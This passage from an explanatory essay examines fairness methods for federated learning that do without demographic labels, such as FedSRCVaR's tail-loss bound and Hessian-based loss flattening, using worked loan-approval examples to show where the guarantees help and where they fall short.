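When a was close to zero, FedSRCVaR did about as well for the worst-served records as the methods that had all the data in one place, and better than both federated baselines. At small values of ρ, the baselines usually had a lower average loss, which is an expected trade-off, but on some datasets FedSRCVaR did better both on average and for the worst-served records. As ρ grew, the methods' results became more similar because the "worst group" then contained most of the records.

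The fairness measure in these tests is the difference between the "worst group", which is the fraction ρ of test records with the highest loss, and the "best group", which is all the others. This difference is positive for any model with unequal losses, even one that treats women and men identically. The tests therefore show that FedSRCVaR lowers the tail loss, but not that Black patients, women, or any other demographic group got a better model. Even when the researchers divided the employment data among three clients by race, they reported results for the highest-loss records, not for each race.

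Papadaki and colleagues chose this deliberately. They point out that the people a model serves worst may not match any single demographic category, and they want a guarantee that also covers groups defined after the model is in use. The proof supports such a guarantee, since a low tail loss means that the loss of every large group is low. But if training cuts the tail loss from 0.9 to 0.7, a particular large group's loss may have fallen, stayed the same or risen, as long as it is now no more than 0.7.

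### Flattening the loss

Another approach to federated training without group labels, designed for human-centred data, reduces the curvature of the loss. If one group's best parameter value is a distance d from the shared value, and the group's loss has curvature h, using the shared value raises that loss by about ½ · h · d². For d = 0.5, the increase is 1.0 when h = 8 but only 0.1 when h = 0.8. Flattening the loss therefore makes each group's results depend less on whose data shaped the model.

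A network has many parameters, so the curvature of its loss depends on the direction. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Clients can add this eigenvalue to their training objective as a penalty, and the server can then weight each client in the average by its error rate and curvature.

This calculation doesn't use the sensitive attribute. But a small eigenvalue, unlike a small tail loss, doesn't limit anyone's loss. If a heart-rate sensor works badly on dark skin, the model's loss for those wearers may be both high and flat. Rewarding clients for low error could even make things worse by reducing the influence of the clients whose users are hardest to serve.

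### How loose the limit can be

The tail loss covers the case in which all the largest losses fall on one group. In the earlier example of 1,000 past loans, the model rejected 140 borrowers who repaid and approved 70 who defaulted, an error rate of 21%. The rate was 22.5% for women and 20% for men. If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, the tail loss is the overall error rate divided by ρ, up to a maximum of 1. Women are 40% of the borrowers, and for ρ = 0.4 the limit is 52.5%. This is so far above women's actual error rate that few auditors would find it useful. For groups that make up 21% of the borrowers or less, the limit is 100%.

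Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is not always close to a group's actual loss. It is closer when losses differ much more between groups than within them. If a speech recogniser fails for almost everyone with one accent and works for everyone else, those speakers make up the tail, and the limit is close to their actual loss. In the loan example, both groups contain a similar mix of right and wrong decisions, so the limit is far from either group's error rate.

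The limit is also informative when a model is very accurate. If the lender's model were wrong about only 2% of borrowers, an auditor could report, without any group labels, that no group as large as the women has an error rate above 5%.

The limit is least useful for small groups. A limit for groups of at least 5% doesn't apply to a minority that makes up 1% of the population, and lowering ρ to 0.01 to include it moves the limit towards the highest loss in the data. Group size is also measured across the whole federation. If a hospital holds 2% of the records and 40% of its patients belong to one minority, those patients are only 0.8% of the total. The hospital could get a much more useful limit for them by calculating its own tail loss with ρ = 0.4.

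### Wrong records and hopeless cases

Mislabelled records can account for much of the tail. Suppose the lender recorded the wrong outcome for 20 of the 1,000 borrowers. A good model has a loss of 0.9 for those 20, because it predicts what they actually did, and 0.1 for everyone else. For ρ = 0.05, the tail is 50 people, including those 20, and the tail loss is 0.42 instead of 0.1. In an audit, this makes the model look worse than it is. The errors do more damage in training, because the method gives those 20 records extra weight and pushes the model to reproduce the lender's mistakes.

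Lahoti and colleagues found that adversarially reweighted learning also degrades when outcomes are noisy, though it works well for groups that are underrepresented or have different rates of the outcome. The method was supposed to be robust to noise, since random errors don't form a region that a simple rule can describe. One likely reason it isn't is that the adversary receives the recorded outcome as an input, so it can use a simple rule such as "high income and defaulted". If nearly all borrowers with high incomes repay, many of the records that fit this rule may be errors.

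Minimising the tail loss can distort predictions even when the records are correct. Suppose 100 borrowers look identical in the data and 90 of them will repay. The model has to give them all the same probability of repaying, p. Let the loss be the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 1 − p for those who repay and p for those who default. Predicting the true repayment rate, 0.9, gives each of the ten defaulters a loss of 0.9, so for ρ = 0.1 the tail loss is 0.9. The lowest possible tail loss is 0.5, at p = 0.5, so a model that minimises it predicts a 50% chance of repayment for a group in which 90% repay.

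In this example the problem disappears once ρ is above 0.2. More generally, Papadaki and colleagues write that below some critical group size, the best model gives every outcome the same probability. In their tests at small values of ρ, such a model did better than the trained models for the worst-served records.

They can answer that the weight a on the average loss is meant to balance the two aims, but this weight has to be large to help here. For the 100 borrowers and ρ = 0.1, the best prediction stays at 0.5 until a exceeds 0.56. A larger ρ is the simpler remedy, but it stops protecting the smaller groups, so choosing ρ means deciding whom to protect. Papadaki and colleagues say ρ depends on a common policy or preference, and they leave the choice of a to policymakers.

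### Low loss and equal approval

A limit on loss does not limit the gap in approval rates. A perfect lending model has a tail loss of 0 for every ρ, but in the example of 1,000 loans its approval rates would still differ by 25 points.

Equal opportunity is closer to what a tail loss can capture, because it concerns a kind of error. When clients count only the borrowers who repaid, they find that the model wrongly rejected 140 of 650. In the worst case for a group of 200 of these borrowers, all 140 belong to it, so its true positive rate could be as low as 30% and the gap as large as 70 points. The actual true positive rate for women is 75%, and the actual gap is 5 points. The limit is valid but much too loose to show whether this lender has a problem.

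Supporters of the approach reply that equal rates are often the wrong goal. Lahoti and colleagues follow the philosopher John Rawls in judging a model by how well it serves the worst-off group. They argue that in health care or face recognition, it is often unreasonable to close a gap by making the model less accurate for the better-served group. If a diagnostic model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, lowering the men's figure to 80% removes the gap without helping any women. *Ethical Fairness without Demographics in Human-Centered AI* (2026) raises a similar objection to equal rates for health models that use wearable sensors, where demographic data are also often missing or too sensitive to collect.

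This reply is strong when people want the model to have a lower loss, as with a diagnosis or a speech recogniser. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests personalisation as one way to give everyone an effective model. A federation could calculate the tail loss after each phone has adapted the model to its owner.

Limiting every large group's loss is less useful for loans. A standard loss counts both approving someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would have repaid as errors, but only the second denies a creditworthy person a loan. Taik and colleagues argue for linking each fairness definition to a concrete harm, which for a lender means at least using a loss that counts only wrongful rejections. Even then, a low limit would leave room for discrimination. If a model rejects 1% of the men and 8% of the women who would have repaid, both groups are within a 10% limit,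 although the women are eight times as likely to be wrongly rejected.
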